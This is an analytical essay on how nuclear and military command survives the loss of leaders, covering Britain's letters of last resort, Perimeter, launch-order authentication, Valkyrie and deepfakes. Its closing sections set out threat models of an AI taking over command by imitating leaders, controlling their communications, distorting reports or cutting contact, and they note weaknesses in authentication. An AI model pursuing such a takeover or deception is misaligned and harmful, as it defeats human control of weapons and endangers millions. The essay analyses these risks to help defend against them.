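Common causes are easy to find in both countries' systems. Gower says that the British command network must have no single point of failure and that it sends messages by several routes and frequencies. But a single submarine has to receive them. A fault in its receiving equipment could cut it off from the navy, the BBC and everyone else at once, and so could an enemy, or perhaps an AI, that was able to jam every channel. A high-altitude nuclear explosion might do the same by burning out transmitters across Britain while leaving most people alive.

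Perimeter's three kinds of sensor measured different physical effects, so one faulty instrument was unlikely to make all three give a false signal. But the sensors could detect only that a bomb had exploded, not whose it was. An accident with a Soviet warhead could therefore have set off all three even if they were working properly, and it could also have cut the local communications.

The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators entered selected information that tended to confirm their existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an American intelligence review which found that this bias contributed to a war scare later in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Adding sources would not have corrected this bias if the same people still chose what to enter.

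Nazir and Imtiaz recommend designing warning systems to slow down automatically when data is strange or conflicting. A British submarine crew can follow this advice because it loses little by listening for another week. A bunker crew has less time to wait, since another salvo could destroy the command rockets or the missiles those rockets are supposed to launch.

### What an enemy should know

Britain publicises the existence of its letters and keeps their contents secret. Gower argues that this deters an attack whatever a prime minister has written, because no enemy can rule out an order to retaliate. A simple calculation supports him. Let G be what an attacker would gain from destroying Britain, D what retaliation would cost him, and p the chance he gives to a letter that orders it. He should hold back if

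p × D > G.

If an attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as he could gain by attacking, believing that the chance of retaliation is slightly more than 1 in 100 is enough to deter him. A prime minister who privately thinks revenge is pointless can therefore write "do not retaliate" without weakening the deterrent, provided nobody finds out. Destroying old letters unread helps, because publishing a series of peaceful instructions would lower attackers' estimates of the chance of retaliation under every later government.

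Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the orders are lawful. Brixey-Williams wants the government to explain what legal advice prime ministers receive when they write the letters. It could do this without revealing any prime minister's choice.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which puzzled Western readers who remembered *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a doomsday machine is useless because its owners have not announced it. Yarynich's explanation accounts for much of this secrecy. If Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders during a false alarm, the Americans did not need to know about it. North Korea, by contrast, has published its promise of an "automatic" strike.

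Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether announcing an automatic launch system makes a nuclear threat more effective. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Respondents first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions of this threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

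The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for using missiles and aircraft anyway, from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to the effect. When a computer would decide instead of Putin, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 11 to 20 per cent.

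Some of that could have come from a sentence telling people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that sentence out. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its extra effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put all three versions to 117 members of Parliament.

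| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not consider the computer significantly more likely than Putin to carry out the threat, or more prone to accidents. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish: MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

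These results suggest that an aggressive government might gain from automating its threats. They are weaker evidence about Perimeter or the letters, which are meant to respond to the destruction of a country, because Putin was alive in the scenario and trying to hold on to conquered territory. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real adversary might suspect a bluff. The explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, since they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

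Publicity can also help an enemy get round the system. Both the letters and Perimeter come into use when communication from the leadership stops. One reader of Naval Gazing jokingly imagined Russia setting up a fake Radio 4 after a third country had bombed Britain, but a convincing broadcast might keep a submarine commander from opening the letter. So might a captured prime minister who went on sending messages to the fleet. Perimeter had the same weakness, because the crew in the bunker would have had no reason to ask who was at the other end of the link to the leadership as long as it was working.

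## Proving that an order is genuine

A submarine captain who does hear from headquarters still has to decide whether to believe the message. Authentication means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it. In practice the receiver has to settle four things:

- Did the message arrive intact?
- Does the sender hold the right codes?
- Is the sender the lawful authority?
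- Is the sender free from coercion, and not acting on false information?

An order can fail solely because its sender is a captive, has no right to command, or cannot authenticate it. Atahualpa was the lawful Inca emperor and sent his orders by his own runners, but he was a prisoner. A spy with a stolen code book can send a correctly coded message without any right to command. A deputy who takes over after a strike on the capital may have that right but lack the codes to authenticate an order.

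### How the United States checks a nuclear order

Only the president may order an American nuclear launch, so the president carries a card of personal identity codes, nicknamed the biscuit. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the launch procedure. Officers in the Pentagon war room listen while the president talks to advisers. Once the president chooses an option, the officers issue a challenge that the president must answer from the card, which takes a few seconds. They then send a message shorter than a tweet directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews, with the war plan, the time of the strike, a code to unlock the weapons and a sealed authentication code.

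Each crew compares the code in the message with a sealed code in its own safe. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes how the National Security Agency, the government's code-making and eavesdropping service, produced these codes. A machine stamped the same random letters and numbers on two plastic cards and sealed both in foil, so that no human saw them. One card went aboard a submarine and the other to Strategic Command, the headquarters for the nuclear forces. A match is strong evidence that the message came from a command post holding the matching card.

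At least two people have to check an order and act on it together. This guards against a rogue or careless officer, though a convincing false message could fool everyone who checks it. Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that stops the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The lock mainly protects weapons in storage and transit. According to War on the Rocks, technicians unlock the warheads of silo and submarine missiles before fitting them, so the lock cannot be used to check a launch order for those missiles. The unlock code in Blair's account presumably releases the launch equipment instead.

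The crews cannot check whether an order came from the president. If the sealed codes match, they assume it did, but Blair points out that only the war room and alternate command centres hold the codes in the message. The crews can therefore authenticate only the command post, which in turn authenticates the president.

| Safeguard | Message intact | Right codes | Lawful authority | Free and well informed |
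|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's code card | No | Yes | Only if the holder is still president | No |
| Conference with advisers | No | No | Partly, if they know the speaker | Partly |
| Sealed code in the crew's safe | Partly | Yes, for the command post | No | No |
| Two-person rule | A second reader may catch an error | Stops one person skipping the check | No | No |
| Code lock on the weapon | No | Yes | No | No |

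It is unclear whether anyone else has to confirm that an order came from the president. The Congressional Research Service (2021) wrote that the defence secretary might do so, or that an officer in the Pentagon command centre could. The current version of that briefing leaves this out, but it includes a statement by Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the chairman would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order. Blair denies that the secretary confirms anything.

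Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, would require two checks before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair likes the proposal partly because hackers might one day generate a false presidential command, including its codes. A break-in at the war room could compromise the codes, but not confirmation from a colleague who had spoken to the president that morning.

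Strategic Command tests its procedures, but the published measure covers only whether crews carry out valid orders, which is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 instruction that his institute obtained under freedom of information law. The instruction defines reliability as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to fire in time. A crew that would accept every false message could therefore score as well as one that would reject them all. The command also assumes a valid order when it estimates whether a weapon will reach its target. It may well test for false orders elsewhere, since the government withheld parts of the document and the results are classified.

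### Identifying a successor

If an attack kills the president, the war room has to take orders from a successor, who must prove both their identity and their right to command. A caller may really be the treasury secretary but have no right to command because the Speaker of the House is alive in a hospital. The caller's authority depends on what has happened to the people ahead of them in the line of succession, who may be unreachable.

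Cold War planners worried that commanders would delay retaliation while waiting for a president who was dead, or give up on one who was alive but could not get through. The Federal Emergency Management Agency ran the Central Locator System to establish who was president or acting president and where that person was. In a handbook from the 1970s, each person in the line of succession had a codename. James Eastland, the president pro tempore of the Senate, was "Fourfinger", and George Shultz, the treasury secretary, was "Fencing Master". Successors gave their addresses and telephone numbers, and an itinerary whenever they left Washington. In an emergency they were to call in with their exact location, and they could tell the operator to clear the line of other calls. By 2009 their aides were entering their movements into a computer system that staff at stations around the country could read.

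A codename that aides and operators know is a fairly weak secret. The itinerary probably helped more, since a caller claiming to be Shultz in Denver is easier to believe if his office had said he would be there. The register could also show who outranked the caller, but not which of those people had died in the past hour. It was also dangerous, because one leak would have given an enemy the whereabouts of every successor.

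Much less is public about the Presidential Successor Support System. It belonged to the National Program Office, which Ronald Reagan's administration created in 1982 to keep national leadership going through a nuclear war. The journalist James Mann described exercises from those years in which teams left Washington, each with a cabinet secretary who would act as president. The teams discussed how an obscure secretary could convince the public and the Soviet Union that he was in charge. One idea was for him to order an American submarine to surface, since only someone in control of the armed forces could do that. This might have impressed Moscow, but the navy would first have had to accept his authority to give the order.

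The rules could remove some of the difficulty by treating anyone who has not reported within, say, thirty minutes as unavailable. If that person turned up later, the acting president would keep command until a formal handover. Officers would then need to establish only who had reported, which a register can record, rather than who was still alive.

### Valkyrie

The German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 could send orders through official channels but had no lawful authority to give them. Hitler had approved Operation Valkyrie, an emergency plan for the Reserve Army to put down unrest inside Germany, for instance among foreign forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht and other conspirators adapted it so that the same troops would occupy ministries and radio stations and arrest party and SS officials. District commanders already had the plan in their safes, so an order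 to carry it out would not seem strange.

Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at about 12.40. Olbricht was unsure whether Hitler was dead, and the orders did not start going out until about four o'clock. Only Hitler and the Reserve Army's commander, Friedrich Fromm, could trigger Valkyrie. Fromm telephoned the headquarters, heard that Hitler had survived and refused to act, so the plotters locked him up and sent the orders in his name. Their teleprinter messages arrived intact from the right office, but Fromm had not authorised them and they falsely announced that Hitler was dead.

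Hitler's headquarters sent contrary orders, and district commanders rang both sides to find out which orders to obey. In Paris, where the military governor was in the plot, troops arrested more than a thousand SS men and police. In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer, who knew nothing of the plot, obeyed an order to seal off the government quarter with his guard battalion. He then went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, whom the plotters wanted him to arrest. At about seven, Goebbels telephoned Hitler and handed Remer the receiver. Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did, because he had met Hitler when receiving a medal, and Hitler told him to crush the revolt in Berlin. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg and Olbricht soon after midnight.

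The call was decisive because the plotters had left Goebbels with a working telephone and because their orders rested on the claim that Hitler was dead, which one conversation with him could disprove. If the bomb had killed Hitler, Remer could not have settled the matter with a call. The orders would still have been unlawful, since Fromm had not issued them, but establishing this would have taken much longer.

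Valkyrie also shows that a continuity plan that sends troops into the capital when the leader dies can give plotters orders that honest officers have already agreed to follow. One protection would be to require that two headquarters in different cities both issue the order, since the Valkyrie plotters controlled only one building in Berlin.

### Whether a voice would settle it today

Software can now copy a particular person's voice, so Remer's test has lost most of its value. A check is useful only if the real leader passes it much more often than an impostor:

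odds after the check = odds before × P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | impostor)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer gets a call from someone claiming to be the leader and at first thinks the caller is as likely to be an impostor as the real leader. He recognises the real leader's voice 95 per cent of the time, and a human mimic fools him 2 per cent of the time. If he recognises the voice, the chance that the caller is genuine rises from 50 to about 98 per cent. If an impostor would instead use a copied voice that fools him 80 per cent of the time, recognising the voice raises that chance only to about 54 per cent.

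The officer can do better by hanging up and ringing headquarters on a line he already knows. Suppose that this call also succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the leader is genuine, and that an impostor could answer it 5 per cent of the time. Together, the voice and the return call make it about 96 per cent likely that the leader is genuine, provided that an enemy who can fake the voice is no more likely to control the line than one who cannot. Remer had some of this protection in 1944, because the call was made to Hitler's headquarters, but Goebbels placed it and Remer had to trust him.

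In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender. It is the best-known imitation of a wartime leader, and it failed. *The Civic Emergency of Cognitive Warfare*, on the commentary blog onepercentrule, recounts that the face flickered, the voice faltered, and Zelensky rebutted the video within minutes. Ukrainian officials had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect a video like this. The blog argues that such fakes do their damage by eroding trust, even when nobody believes them, which is plausible but hard to measure.

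Newer fakes are more polished. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports research by NewsGuard, which tracks false news, on videos in which two legislators appear to call for surrender. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. The view count does not measure how many people were convinced, and legislators do not command troops.

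A Brookings Institution report lists falsified orders from military leaders among the wartime uses of deepfakes, but adds that such tactics "can and often will fail". One reason is that soldiers do not normally take orders from social media. An army can reinforce this habit by telling its troops in advance that a real order to surrender would come only through the command network, and that they should confirm it with the next headquarters up.

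Zelensky could reply quickly to the fake because he was alive, free and able to reach a camera. A leader who has just been killed, captured or cut off cannot do so, and an enemy who planned the strike would know when to release a fake. Iran's supreme leader, who has communicated only in writing or through deputies since March, would have to give up some of his concealment to deny a false video.

### Real commanders and fabricated news

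Deceiving a commander may be easier than impersonating one. A deceived commander's order would pass every code check, because it would come from the genuine commander.

In late 2025, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake-detection software, supplied fabricated material for a NATO experiment. According to the company's account, Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, experienced war planners received detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent, along with a fake news video. They repeatedly ignored the reports in favour of the video and ordered military action in the fictional region because of it.

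This finding would be alarming if it were reliable, but the company's post does not give the number of planners, the share who ordered an attack, or results for any comparison group that did not see the video. The planners were also using hostile analytical tools as part of the test, and these may have misled them instead of the video. People in a military exercise also usually expect a crisis, which may have made the bad news easier to believe.

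NATO's own reports do not confirm Reality Defender's account of the deepfake test. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists an experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence" at an event in Portugal that September, involving three companies, one of them from the United States, and eight supporting experts. This is probably the experiment Reality Defender describes, but NATO gives no results and does not mention deepfakes. Two reports on the closing event a month later do not mention the deepfake test either: NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) and *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) from NCIA, NATO's communications agency. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* retells Reality Defender's post without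 adding independent evidence, though it calls the region "Valkenvania", a name that does not appear in the post.

Fake videos of military events are in circulation. In September 2026, Euronews (2026) exposed a video that imitated one of its own reports and falsely claimed that a Ukrainian soldier had carried out a deadly shooting at a NATO exercise. Two months later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Russian units were fabricating videos of captured towns. If Russian generals believe such videos, they may send genuine orders to hold a town that their troops never took.

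The cheapest defence is a rule against using force in response to a news report until an unrelated source has confirmed the report. American missile warning already works roughly this way. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, officers look for two sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. Software that detects fakes could also help, but commanders who rely on it may be more likely to trust a fake that it misses.

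### The gathering of Iranian commanders in June 2025

Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' Aerospace Force, and several of his staff in an underground headquarters. An unnamed Israeli security official told Fox News that Israel had got the commanders to meet and knew how to keep them there. In some later retellings, a fake telephone call summoned them.

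The Wall Street Journal published a different account, in which the Israelis were alarmed to see the commanders moving and surprised when they gathered in one place instead of scattering. The officers also had an obvious reason to meet, since an Israeli attack was widely expected and the board of the UN's nuclear watchdog had censured Iran the day before.

A forged summons is therefore possible but unproven. The Israeli official's words would also fit a provocation that led the commanders to call a meeting themselves. Israel benefits from the story whether or not it is true, because Iranian officers who believe it will hesitate over the next genuine summons. Chalcuchimac, on the road to Cajamarca, also faced doubt about whether his summons was genuine.

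### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers of results that one of its models had found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The main result is a much faster quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind these methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a review panel, found that the algorithm does not break the two American standards based on lattices, one for exchanging keys and one for signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises moving to the new standards. NIST, which issues the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. The Record reported that American officials had urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and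 widespread threat".

The lattice result does not weaken a random code on a sealed card. Nobody derives such a code from a mathematical problem, so an algorithm has nothing to solve. If a code had ten random letters, a single guess would be right with probability

1 / 26¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 141 trillion,

however powerful the guesser's computer. The security of the cards depends on the people and safes that guard them.

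Digital signatures are more vulnerable to advances in mathematics. A sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it. If someone found a way to calculate the secret key from the public one, they could forge messages that pass this check. Such signatures protect software updates and much of the traffic on modern networks.

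The Pentagon is moving its nuclear communications towards internet-like networks. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, think this makes it harder to meet the requirement that the system withstand cyberattacks and AI-enabled deception. The existing system is a patchwork of more than 250 components. John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months but could not really explain why. Fifty-year-old equipment built along many different paths is hard to maintain, but one mathematical discovery is unlikely to defeat all of it, an advantage that a uniform modern network could lose.

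The usual precaution, called cryptographic agility, is to design equipment so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly. NATO's communications agency worked on this in Istanbul in 2025, at an event where drones used quantum-resistant cryptography to tell friend from foe. Important orders could also carry two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that an enemy would have to break both.

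### A genuine leader under duress

Better codes don't help against coercion, because a captive president who reads the right answer from the card passes the check just as often as a free one. The ratio in the formula for testing a voice is then 1, so the officer learns nothing about whether the president is free.

A leader and a headquarters can agree beforehand on a word that means the speaker is acting under threat. Suppose that a captive leader manages to use it 60 per cent of the time and that a free leader says it by mistake 1 per cent of the time. If an officer starts out thinking the leader is equally likely to be free or captive, hearing the word lowers the chance of the leader being free from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Not hearing it raises that chance only to 71 per cent, because many captives would be too frightened to use the word or would be protecting their families.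 Whether American presidents have such a word is not public.

Advisers who joined the emergency conference call might notice that something was wrong with the president. But Blair reports that over the previous decade, in exercises and real missile alerts, key advisers often failed to join in time. Sometimes the president was left with only the head of Strategic Command, whose briefing might last as little as 30 seconds.

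During the Watergate scandal, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, reportedly told the Pentagon on their own initiative to consult them before carrying out any strange order from President Nixon. They were worried about Nixon's state of mind rather than a captor, but officers faced a similar problem because his orders would have passed every formal test. Blair thinks the step may have been prudent but calls it legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent. An instruction that the president signed in advance, like the proposed standing order about captured leaders, would avoid the legal objection.

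Officers can also ask whether an order makes sense in the circumstances. According to Blair, if a launch order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, American submarines would surface to confirm it. Surfacing would reveal their positions, but submarines usually have time to confirm an order before acting on it.

How carefully an order should be checked depends partly on whether it can be undone. A commander told to pause can stop firing at once and then confirm the message, but an order to surrender or to launch needs confirmation first. Blair expects that an attempt by Strategic Command to cancel a launch order after the crews had received it would almost certainly come too late.

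## Testing the measures against an AI that holds or imitates the centre

The opponents discussed so far have been armies, governments and plotters. An AI system might take their place, either because its developers failed to control its aims or because somebody used it to seize power. No AI has yet taken over a government or commanded its forces by impersonating its leader, so anyone judging how continuity measures would hold up has to reason from human cases such as Cajamarca. The evidence is firmer on how armed forces use AI today and what governments have promised.

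A provincial commander whose leaders are dead or cut off faces much the same problem whether people or an AI are responsible. But capture and imitation could look quite different if an AI carried them out. An AI could hold a leader captive without a cell or guards if it controlled the systems that deliver the leader's reports and carry out the leader's orders. The leader would keep working as usual and sending real orders, but the orders would serve somebody else. An AI that imitated a leader could talk to thousands of subordinates at once, which no human impostor can do.

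### AI in nuclear command by late 2026

No nuclear-armed state is known to let an AI decide whether to launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. However, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, thought it all but certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and planning tools.

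Accounts from 2026 disagree about how quickly militaries are adopting AI for nuclear uses. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it added that AI was entering the cybersecurity of the nuclear command network. In September, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. Kimball was arguing for new restraints and named no system in service, so the June account is probably the better guide to the United States. Public evidence about China and Russia is thinner.

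AI seems most likely to enter the American system through missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing equipment as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what it detects. The Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing a program to filter out false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. Similar tools could recognise a failing sensor, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

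Although none of this hands the launch decision to a machine, Shanahan (2026) said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". The Air Force alone owns more than a hundred nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them, so a commander may not know that AI helped to produce a report. An AI that distorted those reports could gain some of the benefits of holding a leader captive, because the resulting orders would be genuine and pass every check.

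### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had promised much the same in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, though it did not mention AI. A draft of an American declaration on military AI also contained such a promise, but Shanahan notes that the published version left out nuclear weapons.

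Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to be kept under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported plans to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

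They met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the remarks quoted by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would count as a major operation. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

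Governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they have made no formal commitment to renounce one, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A draft American defence bill for 2027 would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee that approved the draft in June did not include one senator's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

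These promises restrain a government that might otherwise hand the decision to a machine, but not an AI that has entered a network without permission. A president who approved a launch because of a false report would also keep them, since a human would have been involved. Kimball complains that the nuclear powers have not even agreed on what human control means.

### The measures against the four losses

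Planners designed most continuity measures with a foreign army or a missile attack in mind. Against an AI they would probably fare as follows.

| Measure | Leaders killed | Leaders cut off | Leaders held and still giving orders | Leaders imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named successors in separate places | Helps, if the successor can prove who they are | Little help unless someone can declare the leader unable to serve | No help until someone suspends the leader | No help, because the office seems occupied |
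| Rule suspending a captive leader | Not needed | May let a deputy act | Helps, if anyone notices | An impostor could misuse it |
| Devolved command | Helps | Helps, but an AI could trigger it | Helps only with a standing order to refuse | Helps only if commanders confirm orders |
| Nuclear pre-delegation | Allows retaliation, perhaps against the wrong country | Dangerous, because an AI may have caused the silence | No help | No help |
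| Letters of last resort and Perimeter | Allow retaliation, perhaps against the wrong country | Less dangerous, because they also need other signs of attack | No help | No help |
| Authentication | Helps a successor who has the codes | No help, because there is no order to check | No help | Strong, unless the AI controls a command post |

The conclusions about dead and isolated leaders rest partly on evidence. Iran's forces kept firing in 2026 after losing the supreme leader and much of the high command, and it would have made little difference to a missile crew if an AI had planned the strike. We rely more on analogy for captive and imitated leaders. Atahualpa's generals obeyed him while he was a captive, and some German officers obeyed the Valkyrie plotters, but in both cases the opponent was a small group of people with limited time.

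A rule that suspends a captive leader's authority becomes riskier when the opponent is good at imitation. An AI with a convincing voice could falsely announce that the president was a prisoner, and officers who followed the rule would then ignore the president's genuine orders. The risk would be lower if someone known to the officers had to see the president in person, though this would take time.

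### Orders that never stop

Britain's letters and Eisenhower's advance authority both took effect only if contact with the leadership was lost, so a steady stream of messages from an AI would have kept either from being used, as long as people believed the messages. This follows from the wording of the rules and does not depend on how clever the AI is.

Subordinates might not believe an impostor for long if the real leader is free to contradict it, as Hitler was in 1944. Leaders who stay out of sight for their own protection, as Iran's has done since March, are easier to imitate.

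Codes make imitation harder, but American missile crews check only that an order comes from the command post, so an AI that controlled the post's messages might not need to imitate the president. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the account in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) show that leading AI models can break into a hardened simulated company network without human help, at least with their safeguards off, nobody defending the network and a setup error giving them a head start. The American nuclear command network is a different target because much of it is old and built along separate paths, and because people have to take the sealed codes out of safes.

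A government could require each regional commander to hear every few days from a particular officer who had met the leader face to face, rather than relying on silence from the centre as the warning. If that officer failed to report, the commander would fall back on advance instructions. This would catch an imitator with perfect control of the radio. But the officers' visits would leave a trail to a leader in hiding, which is a serious drawback when an enemy is looking for somewhere to bomb.

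### Silence that an AI has caused

An AI that cut communications instead of faking them could activate several of these measures at once. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). This has not happened, but a milder version did in 1961, when an overheated relay station silenced American warning lines and bomber crews prepared for take-off.

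The danger depends on what a measure requires besides lost contact. Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions both also required signs of an attack. North Korea's 2022 law looks more vulnerable, because officers might mistake an AI's intrusion into the command system for the hostile attack that triggers a strike. Devolved conventional forces may need only lost contact and a general instruction to act. The strikes on Oman suggest how that can go wrong even in a real war.

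An AI trying to rule through the centre would have good reason to keep in contact with commanders, since any who lost contact and fell back on advance instructions would stop taking its orders. An AI whose aims were served by war or confusion would have more use for silence. An AI could also cut off contact by accident, if it damaged a network while doing something else. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September might help in that case, provided each government believed what the other told it.

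Planners can make a false trigger less harmful by limiting what commanders may do when the centre goes silent. Provincial troops might guard depots and keep order for the first few days, while nuclear forces did nothing without physical evidence of an attack. This weakens deterrence against a human enemy who plans to destroy the capital. A government worried about both dangers faces the always/never dilemma again and can't eliminate either danger.

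### Retaliation against an opponent without a capital

Pre-delegation and the letters of last resort can deter only an attacker who has something the missiles can destroy.

Copies of an AI could run in several countries. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten copies and that the defenders have a 60 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is

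0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

Losing nine copies might matter little to an AI that could carry on with the tenth. An AI may also have aims that no threatened loss would affect. There is little evidence about how an AI would respond to such a threat, and experience with human governments may not apply.

Deterrence might still have some effect, however. The most capable models need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. An AI with long-term aims would also depend on chip factories, power stations and, for now, the people who run them. So it might have a good deal to lose, some of it in places defenders could find. But these places are mostly in or near cities, possibly the defender's own. An American president could hardly threaten a nuclear strike on a data centre in Virginia, and cutting off its electricity would be a far better response.

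If a government or a group of plotters is directing the AI, the threat of retaliation can deter them as usual, once someone has identified them. Advance orders work badly when the attacker must first be identified. Until 1968 the American instructions apparently called for striking China in response to a Soviet attack, and a submarine captain who opens a letter after weeks at sea will know very little about who destroyed London. If no government controls the AI, retaliation would kill millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack, and might leave the AI intact.

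### Separate posts with the same software

Dispersal works against bombs because each bomb destroys one place, but a faulty or compromised program can be in every bunker at once. Shanahan warns that errors from a flawed or manipulated AI model could spread through linked systems, especially where people are not supervising them closely, and that small errors could have disproportionate effects. He is writing about the whole nuclear command network rather than emergency headquarters, but the reasoning applies to both.

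As with the checks on Perimeter and the submarines, even a small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of having several safeguards. If a government gives six regional headquarters the same AI system to summarise intelligence, an enemy who learns how to mislead one headquarters can probably mislead the other five. Using one AI product to defend every site against hackers would create a similar dependence, which may soon become a practical problem if nuclear networks rely more on AI for cybersecurity.

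There is no public record of several command posts failing together because of AI, but other common-cause failures are well documented, including the 1961 relay station failure. Standard software also has advantages, since engineers can repair every copy quickly, and one well-tested system may be safer than six mediocre ones. A reasonable compromise would be to equip most headquarters alike but keep one or two on different equipment, with printed plans and radios that don't use the main network. Their staff would need regular practice, because people who have never worked without a screen would struggle to use a printed plan.

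Hidden dependence is harder to deal with. Two headquarters may use different software and still read reports that the same AI model wrote elsewhere. Shanahan would require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. That would at least show a commander when two apparently separate reports might share a mistake.

### The number of people who must go along

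An AI at the centre would still need other people to carry out its orders. It would have to deceive, persuade or replace officers, technicians, police chiefs and civil servants, any of whom might refuse or ask an awkward question. Suppose that an order needs the cooperation of 50 people and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

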